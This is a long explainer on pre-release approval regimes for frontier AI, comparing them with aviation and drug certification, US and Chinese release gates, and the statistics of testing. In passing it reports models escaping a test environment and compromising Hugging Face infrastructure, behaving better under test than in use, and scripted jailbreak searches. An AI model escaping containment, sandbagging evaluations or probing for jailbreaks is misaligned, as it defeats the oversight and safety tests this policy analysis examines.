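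Oversight continues for as long as an aircraft type is in service. Makers must report serious faults, and the authority can order inspections or repairs across the fleet, or ground every aircraft of a type, as authorities did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Authorities can enforce these orders because each aircraft has a registration, a known operator and a maintenance record, which copies of published model weights do not.

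Type certification leaves less room than the 510(k) route for a product to pass because an earlier one did. It also takes years and relies on agreement about what evidence would prove a feature safe, which engineers and authorities are still working out for software that learns from data.

### Why learned software fits badly

The main standard for aviation software, DO-178C, assumes that engineers write down what the software must do and then write code that does it. For example, a requirement to warn the pilot below 500 feet leads to a line of code that compares the altitude with 500, and a reviewer can read that line. Engineers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it, test each requirement, and check that the tests have exercised the code. They have to do more of this work when a failure would have more serious consequences.

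Suppose the maker adds a camera that helps pilots find the runway, using a neural network trained on photographs. The network recognises runways using millions of numbers that training adjusted to fit the photographs, rather than rules written by an engineer. The surrounding code is short and performs much the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph can exercise nearly all of it. Tests that exercise all the code are valuable evidence for ordinary software, but here they provide almost no evidence about whether the system will find a wet runway at dusk.

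The training photographs partly replace written requirements. If none of them shows snow, the system in effect has no requirement to recognise a snow-covered runway, and a reviewer could read every line of code without noticing the omission. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, describe a gap in the current approach to certification. Their joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019 and, as of August 2025, aimed to publish a standard for it in June 2026.

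The aerospace industry is more optimistic. In a policy statement, the US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) distinguishes learned AI, which stops training before the aircraft enters service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The AIA expects current certification to be largely suitable for learned AI. Freezing the network keeps the system in service the same as the one the authority examined. But it does not make the network's behaviour traceable to written requirements, so the maker still needs another kind of evidence.

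In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what that evidence might be when it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular fields of aviation.

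In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says a maker would have to show that the system works safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions the maker designed it for. For the runway camera, these might include runway types, weather and light. The maker would also have to control how it collects, selects and labels its data, and show that the data represent those conditions. A reviewer could then find that snow is missing from the photographs by comparing them with the declared domain.

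The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to work case by case, agreeing with each company on what evidence is enough for the specific use it proposes. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in use, and recommends an incremental approach. An engineer quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* defends judging a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety" rather than by the technology inside it. On this view, the runway camera may need less evidence about its neural network if conventional software checks the network's output against satellite navigation and warns the pilot when the two disagree.

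The European framework sets out in advance what companies will have to prove, but EASA had to write it with little experience of certified machine learning. The American method builds on real applications, but a decision for one applicant may not help the next. In September 2026 the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policy on any subject. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in February would have the agency publish a plan to improve the papers in which it settles questions about individual applications and, where practicable, to turn them into stable policy.

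In both the United States and Europe, machine-learning systems are easiest to certify when they have a narrow function, do not change after training and leave a person in charge. A frontier model sold as an autonomous agent meets none of these conditions.

### Would the model work for frontier AI?

Carpenter and Ezell identify conditions that help approval regulation work for medicines and devices. They argue that frontier AI does not yet meet several of these conditions, but they do not claim that approval regulation is impossible for it.

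The regulator has to know what it is approving. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. But once customers modify an AI model, test results for the original may no longer apply. Aviation regulators partly address this problem by requiring separate approval for major changes to a certified aircraft. An AI regulator could require a new review when someone substantially alters a model. This is workable for a few large firms but much harder when thousands of customers can make changes in an afternoon.

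A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. A veto over release would come too late to prevent this. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, before a large training run or before a company operates a large data centre. Medicine has a precedent, since a company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug on people.

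Carpenter and Ezell consider the mismatch in testing perhaps the most important. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for. Liver damage, for instance, has established measurements, and trials are often large enough to estimate how frequently it occurs. Frontier AI has no comparable list, and testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banking regulators had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than in use.

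Carpenter and Ezell reply that tests can improve. Drug regulators developed today's methods over time, and they now often accept early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI researchers might find similar early signs of dangerous behaviour. But researchers can check whether shrinking tumours predict survival because they have records of whether many patients survived, and there are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. The reply is therefore more convincing for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice, than for the rare disasters that motivate many proposals for an "FDA for AI".

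The regulator also has to see the tests. Drug trials are difficult to hide because hospitals, statisticians and funding bodies all take part in them. AI companies do much of their testing internally and have reasons to keep the results secret. This obstacle looks easier to remove, since drug trials are open partly because of regulation. Companies must register drugs with the FDA before testing them on people, and a law could similarly require AI developers to register models and give inspectors access.

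Finally, it must be hard for firms to avoid the regulator. Insurers, doctors and pharmacies make it difficult to sell an unapproved medicine on a large scale. Nothing similar stops a developer from putting an unapproved model online, perhaps from another country. But training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so data-centre operators could notice and report it. This check weakens as developers learn to train capable models with less. Competition between countries could also weaken the rules, though Carpenter and Ezell point out that it did not for medicines. Europe once had looser rules than the United States and later moved towards the American standard.

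Their broader answer to all these problems is that regulators can learn. The US drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from the market but not stop new medicines from entering it. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as the reporting duties in California and New York, could be a similar first step.

That process took more than half a century, and disasters drove much of it. Congress acted in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning from disasters may not be possible for the most severe AI risks, because society might not recover from the first mistake. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier models, makes seven recommendations for governments to pursue before such a regime takes effect, and describes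 three of them as urgent.

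## Approval before release for general-purpose AI models

Under a release gate, a developer must wait for an outside test or decision before putting a new model on the market. The gate's designers must decide which models must pass through it and when, who tests them, who may refuse a release, and what happens if the tests take too long. Proposals that sound alike can differ greatly on these points. In June 2026, for example, both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, but under OpenAI's plan the US government could not stop a release.

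### Which models have to pass

The simplest rule requires approval for any model trained with more than a set number of computing operations. The developer knows the approximate number before training starts, and an inspector can check its figure against data-centre records. But developers learn to get more out of the same computing power. Suppose the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a law with its threshold at 10²⁵ would no longer cover a model as dangerous as one it covers today.

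A revenue threshold is even easier to check and spares small firms, but a company's sales reveal little about what its model can do.

A capability threshold targets dangerous capabilities directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule requires a test. A cheap screening test can reduce the number of full examinations. Suppose developers release 100 models a year, of which four are dangerous, and the screen flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The agency then has to examine eight or nine models a year instead of 100, but the screen misses a dangerous model about once every two and a half years.

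In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) combines its thresholds for revenue and research spending with a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the one in California and New York. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

### When the gate applies

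Before training, the authority can examine only the developer's security, its forecasts based on smaller models and its plans for stopping if something looks wrong. After training, testers can examine the model itself, but the developer's staff may already be using it. Requiring approval at release allows the most time for testing, but it also leaves the longest period in which something could go wrong before the authority decides.

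An approval system also needs a rule for updates. If every change requires a new review, developers may put off small safety fixes. If only large changes do, a developer can win approval for a less capable version and then improve it in small steps, much as a series of medical devices can drift away from the first one the FDA cleared. Anthropic proposes requiring a new public report when a model is "materially more capable" than the developer's earlier ones, or when the same or a similar model runs under materially weaker safeguards.

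*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme in which the largest AI projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. As in aviation, the regulator would get involved while the developer is still building the product. However, aviation authorities can draw on decades of agreed requirements when they tell a manufacturer what to prove, and no such list exists for AI. *Certified Safe* lists this among the scheme's main difficulties, along with unreliable tests and developers that deploy without permission.

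### Four American proposals

OpenAI set out its plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), and Anthropic published its framework eight days later. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic's chief executive then outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The table compares the four proposals.

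| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Leaked bill, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before public release | Regular reviews, with extra reports for new models | Periodic reviews of the developer and its models | At the start of training, at internal use and at release |
| Who tests | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator | An evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department | A government agency or an organisation it licenses |
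| Who can stop a model | Nobody in government | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined procedure |
| On what grounds | None | Missing or poor reviews, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |

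#### Testing without a veto

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to make them. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. OpenAI does not want a single institution to act as gatekeeper, and it thinks CAISI needs staff, money and equipment before testing becomes compulsory.

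The plan puts some pressure on developers. Bad findings would embarrass a company and could help injured people sue it later. Federal agencies would also have to stop using models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which matters to developers that want to sell to the government.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan, Khan (2026) considers this combination workable for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a disaster and a published warning does not keep the model off the market. Khan also acknowledges the advantage that companies can release models without an official's approval.

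#### When time runs out

OpenAI wants a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI misses it for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. US drug law also grants automatic permission after a deadline, but it lets the regulator object, which OpenAI's plan does not. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects, and the FDA can stop a trial later.

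Suppose the law allows three weeks for review, each evaluation takes three weeks, CAISI can run two at a time, and four developers apply at once. Two models would reach the market untested. If they had to wait another three weeks for evaluation, the delay would cost $57 million per model, at the $19 million a week from the earlier example.

The benefit of waiting depends on the stakes and on how well the test works. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a test that leads to a fix half the time prevents $50 million of expected harm, slightly less than the delay costs. If the potential harm is $100 billion, the same test prevents $500 million, and automatic permission is clearly the wrong default.

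Automatic permission also gives a developer that expects bad results a reason to apply when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. The extension would remove much of this advantage without letting an overworked agency delay a model indefinitely.

#### A power to block, with limits

Anthropic's June framework includes a power to stop a model, but lawmakers could choose how strong to make it. An agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

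This is weaker than approval regulation, because a model can go on sale unless the agency intervenes.

Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. One is to make it go to court. Another is to let it act only on one of the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect a developer from an official with a grudge. But if an intelligence service discovered a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, the agency might have no grounds to act.

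The October bill set a higher bar. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk had to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A model that could help an amateur make a dangerous virus after a year of work might not qualify, because the harm would not be imminent. A judge might also doubt that a 1% chance of disaster is "foreseeable", though in the worked example that chance easily justified a $50 million precaution.

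Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes further obstacles. The Commerce Department would have to argue its own case in court, separately from the evaluator's findings. The judge would owe no deference to either and would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill did not also require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim rates Anthropic's bill well below the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two House members that also relies on private evaluators, but says Anthropic's has better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

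Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic eventually wanted in law. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because a first draft tends to set the terms for later negotiations. Cimino also promised to rewrite the bill's language on state laws.

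#### Amodei's November plan

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for considerably more regulation. Under his proposal, developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. His condition was that a defined procedure should prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

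Amodei also wants to hold back models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards developers for improving safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination "close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run without showing that disaster was imminent. OpenAI's leaders also favoured limits on capability in an essay published the same day, but Parekh notes that it gave the government no role in enforcing them.

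Another part of the plan is a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for its own models. A waiting period is easy to write into law because it requires no test or pass mark. It gives evaluators time to find problems, but unless someone also has the power to refuse permission, developers can use the model for this work once the period ends, even if evaluators have found a problem. The wait also slows research by less than its length suggests, because developers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

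#### State laws under a federal gate

OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan worries that Congress can cancel state laws in a day while CAISI may need years to develop its tests, leaving neither level of government with a working regime in the meantime. The leaked bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Amodei took a different position in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas.

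Courts would also have a role in a working approval system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that companies should remain liable for careless harm even when they comply with regulations. This matches Shavell's finding that liability and regulation generally work better together.

### China's filing system

China already requires checks before some AI services are released to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this includes providers of ordinary chatbots, whatever the size of the model or the company.

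The process has four steps:

1. The provider, or an assessor it hires, checks the training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
2. The provider sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
3. The provincial office reviews the file and tests the service, then passes the application to the national regulator.
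4. If the national regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list.

The standard is unusually exact. A 2024 technical document, which formed the basis for a national standard in November 2025, lists 31 risks, ranging from content that threatens state power or "core socialist values" to discrimination and violations of privacy. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions. People must check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse at most 5% of a set that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything cannot pass.

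By the end of March 2025 the regulator had listed 346 services, and it has added more since. A firm that builds its product on a listed model can generally use a simpler local registration.

China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without stopping the industry. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because the tests mainly cover chatbots' answers to questions. A 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults, but a single complete answer about making a virus could cause a disaster. The public list omits rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell how often the review blocks a service or improves one. Because the tests cover political content, the safety review also enforces censorship.

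### US control of releases in 2026

The US government began to control releases in the summer of 2026 without publishing any standard that models had to meet. The immediate cause was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding ways to hack software. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a "voluntary framework" for such models.

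Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains how the order works. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, measures a model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark and decides whether the framework covers it. The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which everyone else may use the model. It also states that it creates no mandatory licence.

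Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, under export controls, to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version that Anthropic had revised for the public. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to exclude foreign nationals and withdrew both models from everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again, and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June.

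On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. By early August, the administration had reportedly completed the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

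#### The case for and against secret criteria

The administration aimed to balance innovation with national security. Early access lets officials find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers can use the model to exploit them. The 30-day review is also shorter than the 90 days officials first planned, which developers had objected to. The June action against Anthropic was more contested. According to a Miami Herald column, it arose from a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and officials wanted Anthropic to repair every jailbreak before release. The column suggests that no developer may be able to meet that demand.

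There is a reasonable argument for keeping the cyber benchmark's questions secret. Developers who saw them could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But an agency can publish a pass mark without the questions, as China does with its percentages. The US government could announce what level of hacking ability triggers a review, what safeguards it expects and how long a decision will take.

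The lack of a pass mark weakens the incentive that led the X-ray firm to pay for a clinical study. A developer that does not know what counts as a good result has less reason to pay for better tests and more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, warns that such a system invites favouritism. An administration could give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other, or hold back a company whose competitor it prefers. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when the Commerce Department imposed its controls. The group concedes that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos and that the action may have been legitimate, but without published criteria or reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was.

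Other critics object to the unpredictability of the American approach. Chatham House calls it "volatile", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) finds little coherent strategy behind it. Axios reported that Amodei complained the June order did too little, because it did not make testing mandatory or extend beyond cybersecurity to risks such as biological weapons.

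Whether the system is really voluntary depends on what happens to a company that declines. Reddy argues the incentives push developers to take part. They have to ask to learn whether the framework covers a model, and a say in who gets early access is commercially valuable. A developer could still decline, betting that the government would not retaliate, and if several did, the framework might become irrelevant. Declining looked riskier after the action against Anthropic.

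#### Statutory authority, review and free speech

A US president generally needs authority from Congress to impose a licence on an industry, and the June order invokes no statute. Just Security expects courts to quickly block a mandatory version unless the government can point to a statute that authorises it.

Export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the Act is a poor basis for a general requirement of approval before release because it concerns foreign access to technology, including access by foreigners inside the United States. The Anthropic directive worked as a recall only because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that checked every user's nationality could have kept selling to Americans, even though Americans can also use a model for cyberattacks.

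The Act also exempts most decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, but they have fewer ways to argue that an official judged the evidence badly. A company that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, may have no order to challenge. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

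Requiring approval before release may also raise a free-speech problem. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it reaches the public. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's weights or its answers.

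Even if it does, an approval requirement could be lawful with the right procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and obtain a prompt ruling from a court. OpenAI's plan largely avoids the problem because CAISI could not forbid anything. Amodei's plan could probably be written to meet these conditions. The unpublished framework would be harder to defend, particularly if officials used it to influence a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears they could do in secret.

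### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A requirement for approval before release would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the models, not releasing them.

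The EU AI Act has a similar gap because it generally exempts AI research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. China's measures also leave out models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. OpenAI did report the breach to the European AI Office and disclose it publicly, so regulators could learn from it, but reporting could not prevent it.

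The American proposals would have dealt with the incident very differently. OpenAI's June blueprint calls for incident reports about deployed models. Its periodic outside assessments would also cover internal use and monitoring, so a well-timed assessment might have found weak containment. Under Anthropic's June framework, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that only damaged computers would probably count only if it met another part of the definition, such as catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer. Amodei's November plan comes closest, because it would require a risk assessment before internal use and place outside evaluators inside the company.

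Even if a developer needs approval before using a model internally, the authority cannot demand the results of a hacking test before it allows the model to run, because the developer has to run the model to get them. Testers may also have to switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do. At that stage, the authority can instead check whether the test environment has any connection to the internet, who watches the model and how quickly they can shut it down.

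Requiring permission for every test would slow the search for dangers, since a developer may run hundreds of tests on one model. Approving the test facility instead would take much less time. The United States already takes this approach with the most dangerous pathogens. A laboratory must register with the government and accept inspections before it may keep these pathogens, but it does not need separate permission for most experiments.

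## What testing can and cannot prove about an AI system

Every release gate relies on test results, no matter who runs the tests or makes the decision, so a certificate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If a program that reads X-rays finds all 300 collapsed lungs in a test, its maker can truthfully advertise a perfect score. However, a program that misses 1% of collapsed lungs has about a 5% chance of getting the same score, so the test cannot rule out a miss rate that high.

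### The rule of three

The same arithmetic works for any number of trials. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

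Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. An operation performed 100 times without a death could therefore still kill up to 3% of patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody died in their operations.

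To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials. Under China's standard, people check at least 1,000 of a chatbot's answers. Even if all 1,000 were acceptable, as many as three in 1,000 answers could be bad in use. At that rate, a chatbot that answers ten million questions a day would give 30,000 bad answers daily.

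Good systems will also often fail the test. A system that fails once in 30,000 cases is three times better than a limit of one in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Its developer will want to try again, and a regulator that allows this has to count the attempts. A system exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

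Testing alone cannot confirm that the rarest failures are rare enough, because it would take too long. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft and 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a computer that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions. Ten copies tested in parallel would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2009) put the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about one in 10,000.

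### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Rushby explains the target of one in a billion per flight hour using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and each of those failures had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per hour, there would be about one expected disaster over the fleet's life.

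Aircraft makers meet the target mostly through design. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to the agency's safety rules, they must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and make sure the failure does not cause a catastrophe. To do this, they rely heavily on backup systems. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can check the figure for one pump by running many pumps for a combined 300,000 hours without a failure. They also have to keep the pumps apart, so that a fire or leak in one does not destroy the other.

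Backups work less well for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to solve this by having separate teams write different versions. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 uses and their failures were independent, all three would fail at once only once in a billion uses. Experiments showed that the failures were not independent. Butler and Finelli point out that measuring how often several versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

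Aviation therefore relies on design assurance for software, following the process set out in standards such as DO-178C. This process does not produce a failure rate. Rushby noted that the second-highest level of the standard then in force had eight more objectives than the level below, and asked why meeting them should make a failure 100 times rarer. The FAA also considers numerical analysis alone generally not enough to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and expects engineering judgement as well.

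Another method is to let a simple program watch a complicated one. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 10,000 flights, and assessors estimate a one in 1,000 chance that its monitor contains any fault. Rushby argues that these two figures can be multiplied, which gives one in 10 million. The satellite-navigation check on the runway camera could work this way. The method helps less with a chatbot, because nobody can write a short program that recognises every piece of dangerous advice.

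### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as real use, and that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a program can be much less reliable in one setting than in another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another.

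Suppose the X-ray program finds all 3,000 collapsed lungs in a larger test, 2,700 of them in patients who could stand and 300 in patients lying in bed. The upper bound on its miss rate is one in 1,000 overall, but one in 100 for patients in bed. A hospital that uses the program mainly in intensive care should use the second figure. Neither figure applies if the hospital also has a make of scanner that was missing from the test.

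People who want to misuse a model search for requests that get past its safeguards. Suppose a safeguard fails for one in 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request. Someone who asks once will almost certainly get a refusal, but a script that tries 30,000 random wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the attacker then posts that wording online, the safeguard fails for everyone who copies it. A test with ordinary users' questions would reveal almost nothing about this risk.

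Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of trials without failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the system for a long time without failure. Repeating 30,000 trials may be quick if a computer can mark the answers, but if an expert needs five minutes for each one, the marking takes 2,500 hours.

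Large-scale use also exposes faults that are too rare for testing to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies of a program running at once, a fault that rare would cause an error about every two days.

### One right answer and sixteen

Developers usually report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also be right every time. Its 544 questions are simple for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, and come in groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would answer all four variants in a group correctly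 on four tries each, or 16 times without an error.

The last column below shows how often a model would manage this if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
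| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven percentage points on a single try, but by 29 points when the models have to be right every time. A certificate that gave only the single-try score would leave out most of this difference, which matters to a company that wants a model to do the same task all day without supervision.

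The models did better than the last column predicts because their errors cluster. Across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A tester who asks 1,000 questions 30 times each therefore doesn't have 30,000 independent trials, and if the model is consistent, the results may be little more informative than 1,000 independent trials.

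Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Aviation engineers found the same problem with separately written software. A company that uses one model to check another cannot assume that the checker will catch the other model's mistakes, even if the two come from different developers.

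Scores on the exam also depend heavily on a model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 67.6% of the groups at its highest level of reasoning effort and for 35.3% at a low level. If a test covered only the highest level, a customer who chose the cheaper one would in effect be using an untested system.

Models should make fewer errors on ordinary questions than these scores indicate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per group) correctly. The study did not measure whether they could do so repeatedly.

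### Setting an acceptable failure rate

A test can show that an AI system's failure rate is below some limit, but not what the limit should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first decide what failure rate is acceptable and over what range of inputs, and that engineers then test whether the system stays within that limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's decision to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel.

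For a car's automatic brakes, the engineering test would work like this:

1. The tester collects pictures of pedestrians that the system recognises correctly.
2. A program makes many altered copies of each picture, for example with glare or a scratched lens.
3. For each copy, the tester records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer.
4. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
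5. The tester averages the results over all the pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the limit.

The fourth step uses near misses as well as failures, so it can suggest a much lower failure rate than the rule of three would support, but the estimate depends on an assumption about extreme scores. Suppose the confidence in the best wrong answer averages 20%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the system fails if it reaches 50%. On a bell curve, a score that far above the average occurs about once in a billion times. A few hundred copies could suggest this figure even if none failed. But those copies show only the middle of the curve, and if extreme scores are even slightly more common than a bell curve predicts, the true failure rate could be thousands of times higher.

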